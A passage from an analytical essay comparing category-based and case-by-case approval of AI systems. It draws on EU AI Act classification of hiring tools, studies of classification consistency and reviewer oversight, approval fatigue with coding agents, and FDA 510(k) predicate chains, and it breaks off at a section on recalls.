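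The file also describes a system, not a deployment, so if 500 employers buy the same ranking tool, one file covers them all. Each employer has its own duties, such as following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the tool, monitoring it and telling workers about it. But the employer doesn't need anyone's approval to use the tool for a particular job.

A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years. A provider's own declaration does not expire, but the provider must keep it up to date. The Commission can require outside assessment in the other seven areas too, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Evidence about self-assessment could therefore change the rule if someone collects it.

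### Working through a job-application tool

Suppose a supplier sells employers a tool that summarises job applications. The supplier later adds a feature that highlights "relevant" applications, then one that ranks candidates. Annex III covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, and specifically lists analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

| Version | Likely category | Who decides | What would reveal a mistake |
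|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises | Possibly exempt, if purely descriptive | The supplier, which must record its reasons | Recruiters choose different people when they read the full applications |
| Highlights | High-risk in most designs | The supplier, though an authority can overrule it | Usage logs show that recruiters rarely open the other applications |
| Ranks | High-risk, with no exemption | The supplier, with little room for argument | A product declared exempt shows scores or a "top five" |

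The Commission's recruitment examples do not include a summariser, so the first version has to be judged by comparison with similar tools. Converting file formats, sorting degrees into standard categories, and organising CVs into a database that recruiters search can all be exempt. The draft calls this last task "narrow procedural" but cites the clause on preparatory tasks, which suggests the two categories are hard to tell apart.

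Summarising goes further than these because a summary leaves things out. If it omits the reason a candidate spent two years out of work, or turns a list of jobs into "limited management experience", it has started to shape what the recruiter thinks of the person. In a similar example about visa files, the draft lets software sort documents but not hide them.

A trial would be more informative than the supplier's description. Some recruiters could read full applications while others read the summaries, and the supplier could compare whom each group invites. If the two groups' shortlists differed more than recruiters' shortlists normally do, the summaries would be influencing the outcome. The exemption does not require such a trial, and a rejected applicant could not know that a summary had left something out.

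The highlighting version is harder to defend as exempt, because marking an application as relevant is close to labelling it useful, which the draft treats as a value judgment. The supplier might reply that the tool only finds words chosen by the recruiter, such as "forklift licence", and the Act's preamble lists searching as a preparatory task. But the draft also classifies as high-risk a tool that searches for people who meet a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. The distinction seems to be between finding text and selecting people, and a supplier could move from one to the other with a small change to the screen.

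There is little doubt that tools that rank job candidates are high-risk. The draft puts a tool that lists the "top 5 candidates" in this category even if recruiters can override it. Ranking people by suitability also uses personal data to evaluate them, so it is almost certainly profiling. The supplier must prepare the full documentation, but it still carries out the assessment itself.

The supplier might try selling the summariser, the highlighter and the ranker as separate products. To prevent this, the European Commission's draft treats linked systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A module that would be exempt alone loses its exemption in such a combination. The rule also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. If one agent extracts work histories, a second compares them with the job description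 and a third invites the best matches, the three count as one system.

A component can still be exempt if it is separate and does not feed into the decision. A tool that only schedules interviews would normally be exempt. This rule works well when one supplier designs the whole arrangement. If an employer bought the three tools from different suppliers, it is less clear who would notice the combination, since each supplier might correctly describe its own tool as harmless.

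### When the system or its purpose changes

All of these classifications depend on intended purpose, which the Act takes from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. When the supplier adds a ranking feature, it changes that purpose, and its reasons for exempting the summariser no longer apply. The supplier would have to classify the new version before releasing it.

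Under the Act, a system that is already high-risk needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same employer continues to use it. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

Providers can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. If the ranking tool keeps learning from recruiters' choices, the resulting changes do not count as substantial modifications as long as the original file describes how the tool and its performance will change. Medical device regulators accept similar plans, but for a hiring tool the provider both writes the plan and judges whether it is acceptable. The original assessment is less informative about the tool employers use a year later when the plan is broader.

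A system's use or surroundings can also change over time. An employer might start using a tool developed for office jobs to hire warehouse staff, or a recession might change the mix of applicants. Providers of high-risk systems must collect information about how their systems perform in use, and deployers must monitor them and suspend use if they find certain risks. These duties don't apply to exempt systems, so a summariser that gradually becomes a recruiter's main source of information could go unexamined for years.

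The Act is also easier on older systems. Under the draft guidelines, a high-risk system that was on the market before a cut-off date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The rule spares companies from redoing old work, but it gives them a reason to release a system early and then avoid improving it much.

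Article 25 covers changes made by someone other than the provider. An employer or other third party takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

- it puts its own name on a high-risk system
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- it changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk

An employer that adapted an exempt summariser to rank candidates would be in the third situation. The original supplier would no longer count as the provider of that system. It would still have to share technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

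### A general-purpose assistant

A manager without a dedicated hiring tool could paste 200 job applications into a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, and ask for the ten best candidates. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user in such cases defines the intended purpose by choosing the specific use, and may therefore take on the provider's duties.

That reading fits awkwardly with the Act's definition, which refers to the use the provider intends. The European Commission's draft also looks first at the provider. Under the draft, an assistant counts as high-risk if its instructions, contracts and advertising present it as suitable for nearly everything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. This is especially likely if such uses are feasible and easy to foresee. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.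 The MHRA has a similar rule on disclaimers.

Whether the developer excludes hiring as a use largely determines who prepares the technical documentation. If the developer does not exclude it, the assistant may be high-risk from the start, and the employer is an ordinary deployer. If the developer excludes it convincingly, an employer that uses the assistant to rank candidates anyway may become the provider. The employer would then need technical documentation for a system it did not build, possibly without the developer's help. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to exclude hiring on paper, whether or not they expect customers to comply.

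It is uncertain whether using a chatbot for one afternoon changes its purpose in the legal sense. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Enforcement would be difficult in any case, because the manager may not know the rule exists and the authority has no list of companies that use chatbots this way. The authority would probably learn of a mistake only if a rejected candidate complained and the employer had kept the chat.

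### What the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed linking their start to the availability of standards and other support. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies now know when they must comply, but the rules could start to apply before the standards exist.

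The Commission also proposed a change that would have made the exemption harder to police. Under the original Act, a provider that declares a listed system not high-risk must register it in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement to reduce paperwork, arguing that these systems perform only narrow or procedural tasks. But that is the provider's own claim, and registration helps others check it. Without registration, providers would still have had to document their reasoning, but authorities often wouldn't have known whose documents to request. Biber and Ruhl saw the same weakness in general permits that don't require users to report.

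Registration appears to remain mandatory for providers that use the exemption. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the political agreement of May 2026 restored the requirement. The Commission's draft guidelines, published twelve days later, already give the postponed dates and still list registration as a duty of these providers. They also encourage buyers to check the database. An employer could look up the summariser there and ask the supplier why it considers the product exempt.

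The public will not be able to check entries for biometric, police and migration systems used in law enforcement and border control, because these go into a restricted part of the database. Registration also doesn't help when providers wrongly believe their system is outside Annex III altogether, because they have no reason to register it.

### Fixed categories or tests

The Act could classify systems based on tests of what they do. It already does something similar for general-purpose models, the large models on which many AI products run. Developers of the most capable ones have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the Commission can also identify such models using benchmarks and other technical tools. A developer can argue that its model does not pose the relevant risks, but the Commission decides.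 The new ban on intimate images also covers a system that people can readily use to produce them, even if the provider did not intend that use, unless the provider has taken adequate precautions.

Two suppliers could describe their summarisers in identical words, even though one might change whom recruiters invite and the other might not. A rule based on the description would treat both products alike, but a trial could reveal the difference. Suppliers would also gain less from relabelling a product, since a new description would not change the trial's result. An authority could repeat the trial after an update to check whether the product's effect had changed.

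Defenders of fixed categories can reply that suppliers need to know the rules before they build a product. By the time a trial shows that its tool is high-risk, a small company may have spent its budget. Trial results could also make the same product high-risk at one company and exempt at another, because a recruiter with ten applications may read them all while one with 500 may rely on the summaries. Someone would have to decide how large a difference in shortlists matters, and suppliers would look for the trial most likely to give the result they want. A published list settles the question once for everyone, which is the saving Kaplow attributes to rules.

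That certainty is real for a tool that ranks candidates but much weaker for a summariser, even though the Annex III part of the draft guidelines runs to more than 140 pages. A supplier can follow a reasonable reading of the guidelines and still find that an authority disagrees. The value of fixed categories therefore depends partly on whether different people classify the same system the same way, which experiments can measure.

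The list could stay as it is, with tests required only of providers that claim the exemption. At present, their file must describe the system's purpose, explain why it falls within Annex III, identify the condition that exempts it and explain why it does not profile people. The draft does not require them to measure how much the system influences decisions. Requiring a trial for an interview scheduler would waste money, but a trial would be more worthwhile for tools whose output recruiters read before they choose whom to interview.

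## What experiments and surveys show about sorting systems and judging single cases

Category approval depends on people sorting systems correctly, while individual approval depends on reviewers judging each case well. Researchers have tested both skills, though seldom on real decisions about AI deployments. People often disagree about which category a system belongs to. Panels reviewing single cases often disagree too, and people who check an algorithm's output can miss many of its errors.

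### Classifying systems from a description

Liebl and Klein (2023), in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, tried to classify 106 business systems under drafts of the AI Act. They worked for appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry. The systems came from a public library covering ten company functions. They rated 19 systems high-risk (18%) and 44 low-risk (42%), and thought one might be prohibited. They could not decide about the other 42 (40%). The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, while the European Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

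The share of unclear cases varied by business function. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems were low-risk, but seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear. A list of categories may therefore work well for hiring tools even if it works badly for accounting software.

Some of the doubt came from the wording of the law. For example, cameras on a bridge can check passing trains for damage. They are not part of the train, but a missed fault could cause an accident, so it was unclear whether they were a "safety component". Clearer law would help in cases like this. In other cases the description of the system had too little detail, and a longer form would help. The published shares do not separate the two kinds of case.

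The 40% is not a good estimate for today. Lawmakers have since changed the text, and the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines answer at least one of the questions that appliedAI raised, about companies that must check for money laundering. appliedAI was also campaigning for clearer rules, which gave it a reason to look for doubtful cases. But its discussions with EU institutions are still informative, because they suggested that most of the doubtful systems could be low-risk, while Liebl and Klein expected companies to treat such systems as high-risk to be safe.

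### Sorting with a decision tree

Liebl and Klein asked whether different people would classify a system the same way, but they did not test it. Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) ran a small test in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*. They recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, and used eight one-sentence descriptions of AI systems. Four were obvious cases that the draft Act covered, such as a spam filter. The other four came from academic and professional literature on hard cases, such as a system that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going.

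Each participant sorted four of the systems into the draft's four risk levels using only extracts from the law. They then sorted the other four with a decision tree, a series of up to 12 questions that leads to a risk level. Hanif and colleagues scored accuracy only on the obvious cases, because the hard ones had no authoritative answer. The times below are averages calculated from each participant's published total.

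| | Legal background (7 people) | Other backgrounds (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on obvious cases, without tree | 71% (10 of 14) | 61% (11 of 18) |
| Correct on obvious cases, with tree | 79% (11 of 14) | 67% (12 of 18) |
| Time per case, without tree | 76 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Time per case, with tree | 133 seconds | 80 seconds |

Overall accuracy rose from 66% to 72% with the tree, but that is only one more correct answer in each group, which could easily be chance. The difference in speed is clearer. All seven legal participants took longer with the tree, while seven of the nine others were faster. Everyone used the tree second, so practice may explain some of the faster times, but it doesn't explain why the legal participants slowed down.

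About a third of the answers on obvious cases were wrong without the decision tree, and more than a quarter were wrong with it. One obvious case was a system that recognises patients' emotions. Even with the tree, nearly half of the people who classified it chose "limited risk" and the rest chose "high risk". They disagreed about whether the system could significantly harm fundamental rights, which is the first question in the tree and one that users still have to judge for themselves.

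Hanif and colleagues also measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. With the tree, agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.44 on the obvious cases but fell from 0.23 to 0.09 on the hard ones. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 to draw even tentative conclusions from such ratings.

These error rates come from 16 people applying a draft law that has since changed a lot, so they are weak evidence of how often companies misclassify systems now. But the source of the disagreement remains, because providers that claim the final Act's exemption still have to make similar judgments, such as whether a task is narrow enough to qualify.

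### Practitioners classifying their own systems

People may do better with systems they know well. For *Self-Service or Not?* (2025), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, who work at Siemens, built an online decision tree based on the final Act and tested it on employees of a multinational company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven people each applied it to one of their own AI projects while researchers watched, and another 67 used it alone.

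Twenty-one of the 67 said they had difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether other EU product laws cover the system and require an outside assessment. Answering it can take detailed knowledge of any of 20 laws. In the observed sessions, people also struggled with systems that had many functions or were still in development, which suggests that general-purpose assistants would be especially hard to classify.

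Schnitzer and colleagues measured how people used the tool and how confident they felt, not whether their answers were correct. The 46 people who did not report difficulty may have classified their systems correctly or made mistakes without noticing. The observed sessions give some reason to worry about such mistakes. When the tool asked about prohibited practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse their system rather than what it was intended to do, which often led them to the wrong category.

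Offering expert help may not solve this. Users rated the chance to contact an expert as the most helpful form of support, but only 9% of the 67 clicked to see the contact details. People who misread a question without realising it have no reason to ask for help. A company that lets staff classify their own projects could have an expert recheck a random sample, including projects whose owners felt sure of their classification.

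### Public views of the risk tiers

Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, surveyed 1,421 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States and analysed 1,413 responses. The survey described 48 systems in one sentence each. The Act treats 12 of these as minimal-risk, 26 as high-risk and 10 as prohibited. Each person rated four randomly chosen systems on the danger they posed to 13 rights and values, such as health and democracy, from 0 (no risk) to 6 (extreme risk).

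People rated the risks as moderate, with averages across all the systems ranging from 2.57 for the environment to 3.76 for personal data. Prohibited systems scored higher than minimal-risk ones on most of the 13 measures, but always by less than one point. Most people wanted all 48 systems regulated, including one that summarises books. Few wanted bans, although about one in four would have banned some of the systems that the Act prohibits.

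One reading is that these answers undermine the Act's tiers, because people want some protection from every AI system. EU data protection law works this way, with duties that apply to all processing of personal data and become heavier as the risk rises. This reading also fits the results of a 2020 public consultation, in which only 39% of the citizens who responded agreed with limiting mandatory requirements to high-risk systems, compared with 55% of businesses.

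Alternatively, lay people may not distinguish well between the risks of different systems, in which case their ratings are a poor guide to where the lines between categories should go. Lima and colleagues consider both possibilities. They also point out that a one-sentence description omits a lot of detail, so two people rating a tool that grades exams may have pictured very different tools.

The survey cannot show which reading is right, because "regulated in some way" was the middle of three options and could mean anything from a warning label to regular inspections. Someone who chose it for the book summariser might be happy with tiers as long as the lowest one had a few rules. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, that would be a general permit with conditions instead of an exemption. Respondents also did not have to apply the Act's criteria, so the survey is not evidence about whether a company's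 compliance staff could do so.

### When several panels judge the same case

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has run the largest of these tests of whether two panels reach the same decision. In 2014 and 2021, it sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the 2021 committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If each committee had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. The 2014 committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%.

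These figures make the committees look more consistent than they were, because most papers were rejected by both. In 2021, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes a similar result for 2014.

Reviewers of AI deployments may have the opposite problem if they approve nearly everything. Suppose two hospital committees review the same 100 proposals and each refuses six, with only one refusal in common. They agree on 90 of the 100, yet whether a dangerous proposal gets through depends heavily on which committee sees it.

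The NeurIPS reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review, much as a trigger can send an unusual deployment to a specialist. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Either set alone would have sent only about half of the 42 flagged papers to the ethics reviewers. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to uncertainty about what to flag. More specific triggers might therefore work better than asking reviewers to raise any concern they have, though nobody established which flags were justified.

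After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews and asked about the disagreement. In 48% of responses, the leaders called the paper borderline and said there had been no real disagreement. In some other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Disagreement over borderline AI deployments may do little harm, but a missed fault could injure someone.

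Reviewing papers is only loosely similar to approving AI deployments, because a conference selects the most interesting work, while a hospital decides whether a tool is safe enough and can attach conditions to its use. Research ethics committees are a closer match because they review plans that could harm people.

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same proposal to 12 British ethics committees. The committees had agreed to take part in an exercise of this kind but did not know which proposal was the test. The proposed trial would compare feeding premature babies during blood transfusions with withholding their feeds, and would enrol them unless their parents opted out. Nine committees approved it, and three refused because they considered opt-out consent invalid.

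England's Health Research Authority, which oversees ethics committees, runs similar exercises openly. Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed two of them in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*. In the first, 15 committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine. Nine gave a provisional opinion, which lists the changes needed for approval, and six gave an unfavourable one. In the second, a study of sleep boxes for newborn babies received 15 provisional opinions and five unfavourable ones.

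| What the panels reviewed | Number of cases | Panels per case | Pairs of panels that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, 2014 | 166 | 2 | 25.9% |
| Conference papers, 2021 | 882 | 2 | 23.0% |
| Feeding trial for premature babies | 1 | 12 | 41% |
| Herbal medicine trial | 1 | 15 | 51% |
| Sleep box study | 1 | 20 | 39% |

The ethics committees' rates in the last column are calculated from their verdicts and cover every possible pair. They are higher than the conference's rates, but each comes from a single proposal, and all three proposals had features committees were likely to argue about. Committees would probably agree more often on routine studies. Only 27 of the 88 committees the Authority invited agreed to take part in Gale and colleagues' experiment, and they may not be typical.

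The committees' reasons varied more than their verdicts. The 15 that reviewed the herbal medicine trial raised 130 different themes, only eight of which came up in more than half of the committees. Similarly, two hospitals could both approve an AI supplier's product "with changes" but ask for different changes.

Talking to the applicant can resolve some concerns. Nine committees questioned the opt-out consent in the feeding trial, but six of them approved it after the researchers replied. The committees in the Authority's exercises could not ask the researchers anything. An AI review done entirely on paper may therefore produce refusals that a short conversation would have prevented.

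A general rule could also have prevented some of the disagreement about the feeding trial, and Gale and colleagues called for guidance on opt-out consent. Hospitals could similarly agree on whether patients must opt in to an AI scribe and leave ward-specific questions to local reviewers. Such a rule would not help when one committee spots a technical fault that another overlooks.

Agreement between the 2021 NeurIPS committees was about 0.35 after correcting for chance. By the same measure, agreement among Hanif and colleagues' participants was 0.32 to 0.44 on obvious cases and much lower on hard ones. The tasks are too different to show whether sorting or case review is more consistent, but the figures are little evidence that either is reliably consistent.

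### Whether people catch an algorithm's errors

Many approvals, including the British exemption for summarising tools, assume that a person will check the system's output. This safeguard depends on the person noticing errors.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system programmed to be either fair or discriminatory. The researchers report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

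The professionals departed from the advice almost half the time, so they were clearly not approving everything. But they were no more likely to reject advice from the discriminatory system than from the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The European Commission reports that using the fair system reduced gender bias, though participants' own biases still affected their choices. These results are a reason to test a hiring tool before approving it and not to count on recruiters to correct it afterwards. In interviews, participants also said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may not have cared much about correcting the advice.

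Medical experiments have found more deference to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

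No real AI product was involved, and the share of wrong suggestions was high. Fewer errors would not necessarily make reviewers better at spotting them. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less incentive to make an effort as an AI system becomes more accurate. In principle, a better system could then lead to worse decisions overall. An approval based only on the software's accuracy would not account for this effect.

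*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice greatly improved their diagnoses, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. According to the review, people defer more when an output is hard to check, and explanations from the system do not reliably help. A doctor who has just seen a patient can check an AI scribe's note from memory, but checking a discharge summary may require rereading weeks of records, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

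However, people do not always defer to algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several other studies report frequent overrides. Overriding the tool does not always improve predictions. In another experiment, people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone. Evidence also suggests that some judges outperform the algorithm, so it matters who reviews its recommendations.

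*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying on mostly artificial tasks and indirect measures of success. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to hold in a hospital or a bank. They also concern people who check single outputs, whereas a committee that approves a deployment can ask for test results covering thousands of outputs. The experiments are most relevant when a committee approves a tool on the understanding that staff will check its work. The committee could test those checks in a trial by adding known errors to some drafts and counting how many staff find.

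### Approval prompts and fatigue

Software developers now face an extreme form of individual approval. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, often need the developer's permission before each action, which can be as small as a single command.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt did not explain what the action would do. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Since the analysis covers only reported problems, it cannot show how often automatic approval causes harm or how much harm careful approval prevents.

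Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A log with 200 approvals is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered each request. This matters if a company uses the log to decide which actions to approve automatically, because approvals given out of habit or tiredness can be mistaken for signs of trust.

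Fatigue can also turn individual approval into category approval unintentionally. A developer who is tired of approval prompts switches them all off, which permits a much broader class of actions than a carefully written rule would. The developer could instead permit routine actions, such as reading files in one folder, and keep the prompts for deletions.

Fewer approvals do not always mean less oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking every step in advance to watching for signs of trouble, which works only if they can step in before the damage is done.

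A committee that considers ten deployments a month is in a very different position from a developer who answers hundreds of prompts. A central office that must clear every AI project in a large company is more like the developer, especially if most applications look alike and managers press for quick answers.

### Comparing the two approaches directly

None of these experiments tested the same set of AI deployments under both category and individual approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closer by comparing three ways to control an AI agent. Users either write rules in advance, approve each action themselves or leave the decisions to an automated reviewer. The rules can also send an action back to the user for a decision, like the triggers in a general permit.

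The comparison covers how often the agent completes the necessary actions, how often the controls stop it from doing more than it should, how many prompts users see and how much time they spend. These outcomes would also suit a study of deployments, because they include the time review takes and the useful work it blocks. But an agent's action can be judged within minutes, while a hospital might need months to learn whether a tool has harmed patients.

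A similar study of deployments could give 100 proposals to people who sort them using written categories and to committees that review each one in full. Several people or committees would need to judge each proposal independently, so that researchers could measure consistency as well as accuracy. Some proposals should contain known faults, because answers are hard to score when nobody knows the right one, as Hanif and colleagues' hard cases show.

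The study should also give some applicants a reason to prefer the lighter category. Hanif and colleagues' participants gained nothing by calling a system low-risk, whereas a supplier can save months of work. Error rates among neutral participants may therefore understate how often suppliers would put their own systems in too light a category.

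## What medical device records and hospital reviews show

Unlike experiments on approval, the approval of medical devices in the United States involves makers with a strong interest in the outcome and has left years of records on what happened afterwards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995. It publishes summaries of its decisions and keeps public databases of recalls and reported faults, so researchers can follow a product from the argument for approving it to the problems that came later. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, call the FDA's list of AI devices the most comprehensive long-run record of its kind in any country.

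The list had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Lee and Youn counted 1,430 entries up to the end of 2025, of which 1,376 (96.2%) reached the market through a route called 510(k).

More than half of those 1,430 authorisations date from 2023 or later. Because each entry is an authorisation, an updated version of a device can appear as a separate entry. The FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and it warns on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive.

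### Clearance by comparison

Under 510(k), a maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA usually decides within 90 review days, and the law does not require a clinical trial.

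Two other routes examine a device more on its own merits. De Novo is for new kinds of device that pose low to moderate risk and have no predicate. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a regulatory class with its own requirements, and later makers can use the device as a predicate. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and typically requires clinical evidence about the product itself. It is very rare for AI devices. In 2024 the FDA authorised 159 AI devices through 510(k), nine through De Novo and none through premarket approval, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025).

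The 510(k) route lies between category approval and individual approval. An FDA reviewer reads a file about each product and can ask for more tests or refuse clearance, which is more than a general permit involves. But the reviewer mainly asks whether the product is enough like one already on sale, so the case for its safety rests partly on an earlier judgment about a different product.

Through De Novo review, a decision about an individual product can create a category. In 2017 the FDA authorised QuantX, software that helps radiologists judge whether a breast lesion looks cancerous. The FDA created a class for QuantX, and makers of later products in that class must show that their software improves doctors' readings. This requirement works like a condition of a general permit, except that the FDA checks compliance before each product goes on sale.

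Makers have a good reason to look for a predicate. In 2024 the median review took 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo request. Some of that difference must arise because new kinds of devices take longer to assess. Still, a maker that can describe its product as similar to an existing one may save seven months, much as builders save time by fitting a project into one of the Corps' nationwide permits.

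Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that comparing medical AI with older products is a mistake, because the 1976 law behind the comparison was written for physical objects. A machine-learning model is a set of statistical relationships, and its similarity to an older product reveals little about how it will behave. Kim would move medical AI to the FDA's drug centre or to a new centre of its own. The argument against comparison is strongest where a 510(k) file contains little else, and weaker for device classes like QuantX's, which require performance studies.

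### How small differences add up

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these devices had a first-generation predecessor that did not use AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates. The pattern continued in 2024, when 50 of the 141 different devices that served as main predicates did not use machine learning.

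A predicate device without AI can still be suitable. If software now automatically traces the outline of the heart, the manual tracing a technician used to do is a sensible benchmark. A change of task is more worrying, because the older device's record may not be relevant to the new task. One chain of predicates that starts with QuantX went from breast cancer to heart disease in two steps.

| Device | FDA decision | What it helps doctors assess | Predicate |
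|---|---|---|---|
| QuantX | De Novo, 2017 | Breast lesions, mainly on MRI scans | None |
| Koios DS for Breast | 510(k), July 2019 | Breast lesions on ultrasound | QuantX, and an earlier product called ClearView cCAD |
| EchoGo Pro | 510(k), December 2020 | Coronary artery disease on ultrasound of the heart | Koios DS for Breast |

The first step, from QuantX to Koios, kept the organ and the disease but changed the type of scan. Innolitics' *Real-World Evidence*, which reproduces the FDA summary for Koios, describes a study in which 15 doctors read 900 breast cases with and without the software. The second step, from Koios to EchoGo Pro, kept ultrasound but changed the organ and the disease. Each device shared something important with the one before it, but QuantX and EchoGo Pro share little beyond helping a doctor classify part of a medical image.

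The second step was possible because the comparison was worded broadly. Innolitics' *EchoGo Pro* reproduces a summary in which the maker describes both products as diagnostic aids that use machine learning to help trained doctors analyse ultrasound images and sort them into categories. That description applies equally to images of the breast and the heart. EchoGo Pro is still officially classified as software for "lesions suspicious of cancer", although it looks for narrowed arteries.

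The maker of EchoGo Pro aimed to beat the score of its predicate, Koios, on a standard measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Koios had scored 0.882, and EchoGo Pro scored 0.927. But sorting breast lesions may be harder or easier than spotting heart disease, so Koios's score is a poor guide to what a heart patient needs. The maker also had better evidence, which showed that doctors diagnosed more accurately and agreed with each other more when they used EchoGo Pro. The chain therefore shows that a class can come to include a very different product without anyone deciding that it should, but not that EchoGo Pro is unsafe.

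Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (*Beyond the Black Box*, 2024) looked for such mismatches among 98 AI devices that help radiologists detect, diagnose or prioritise disease. They reported none among 73 devices, most of which move urgent scans up the queue. The other 25, which help with diagnosis, all descended from QuantX or OsteoDetect, a tool for finding broken bones. A breast cancer tool called Transpara named OsteoDetect as its predicate and then became the most common predicate for later breast tools. Another fracture tool became the predicate for software that detects collapsed lungs.

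The problem is older than today's AI. *Left to Their Own Devices* calls it "predicate creep" and gives the example of a test for a tumour's origin, which the FDA cleared in 2008. The test's predicate was software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, and that software's predicate was a screening test for illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database.

Chains can also pass on weaknesses. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that equivalence supports the conclusion that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate, so a maker can clear an ineffective device by comparing it with another ineffective one. It cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a predicate that has itself been recalled. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient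 outcomes* that a gap in the testing of one device can similarly spread to all its descendants.

Unlike the kinds of drift described earlier, this kind can happen without any change to an approved product. The category drifts through a series of decisions that are each reasonable. A reviewer could limit this by comparing each new device with both the first and the latest device in its chain. Koios would probably pass such a check, but EchoGo Pro would be much harder to justify.

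### What the recalls show

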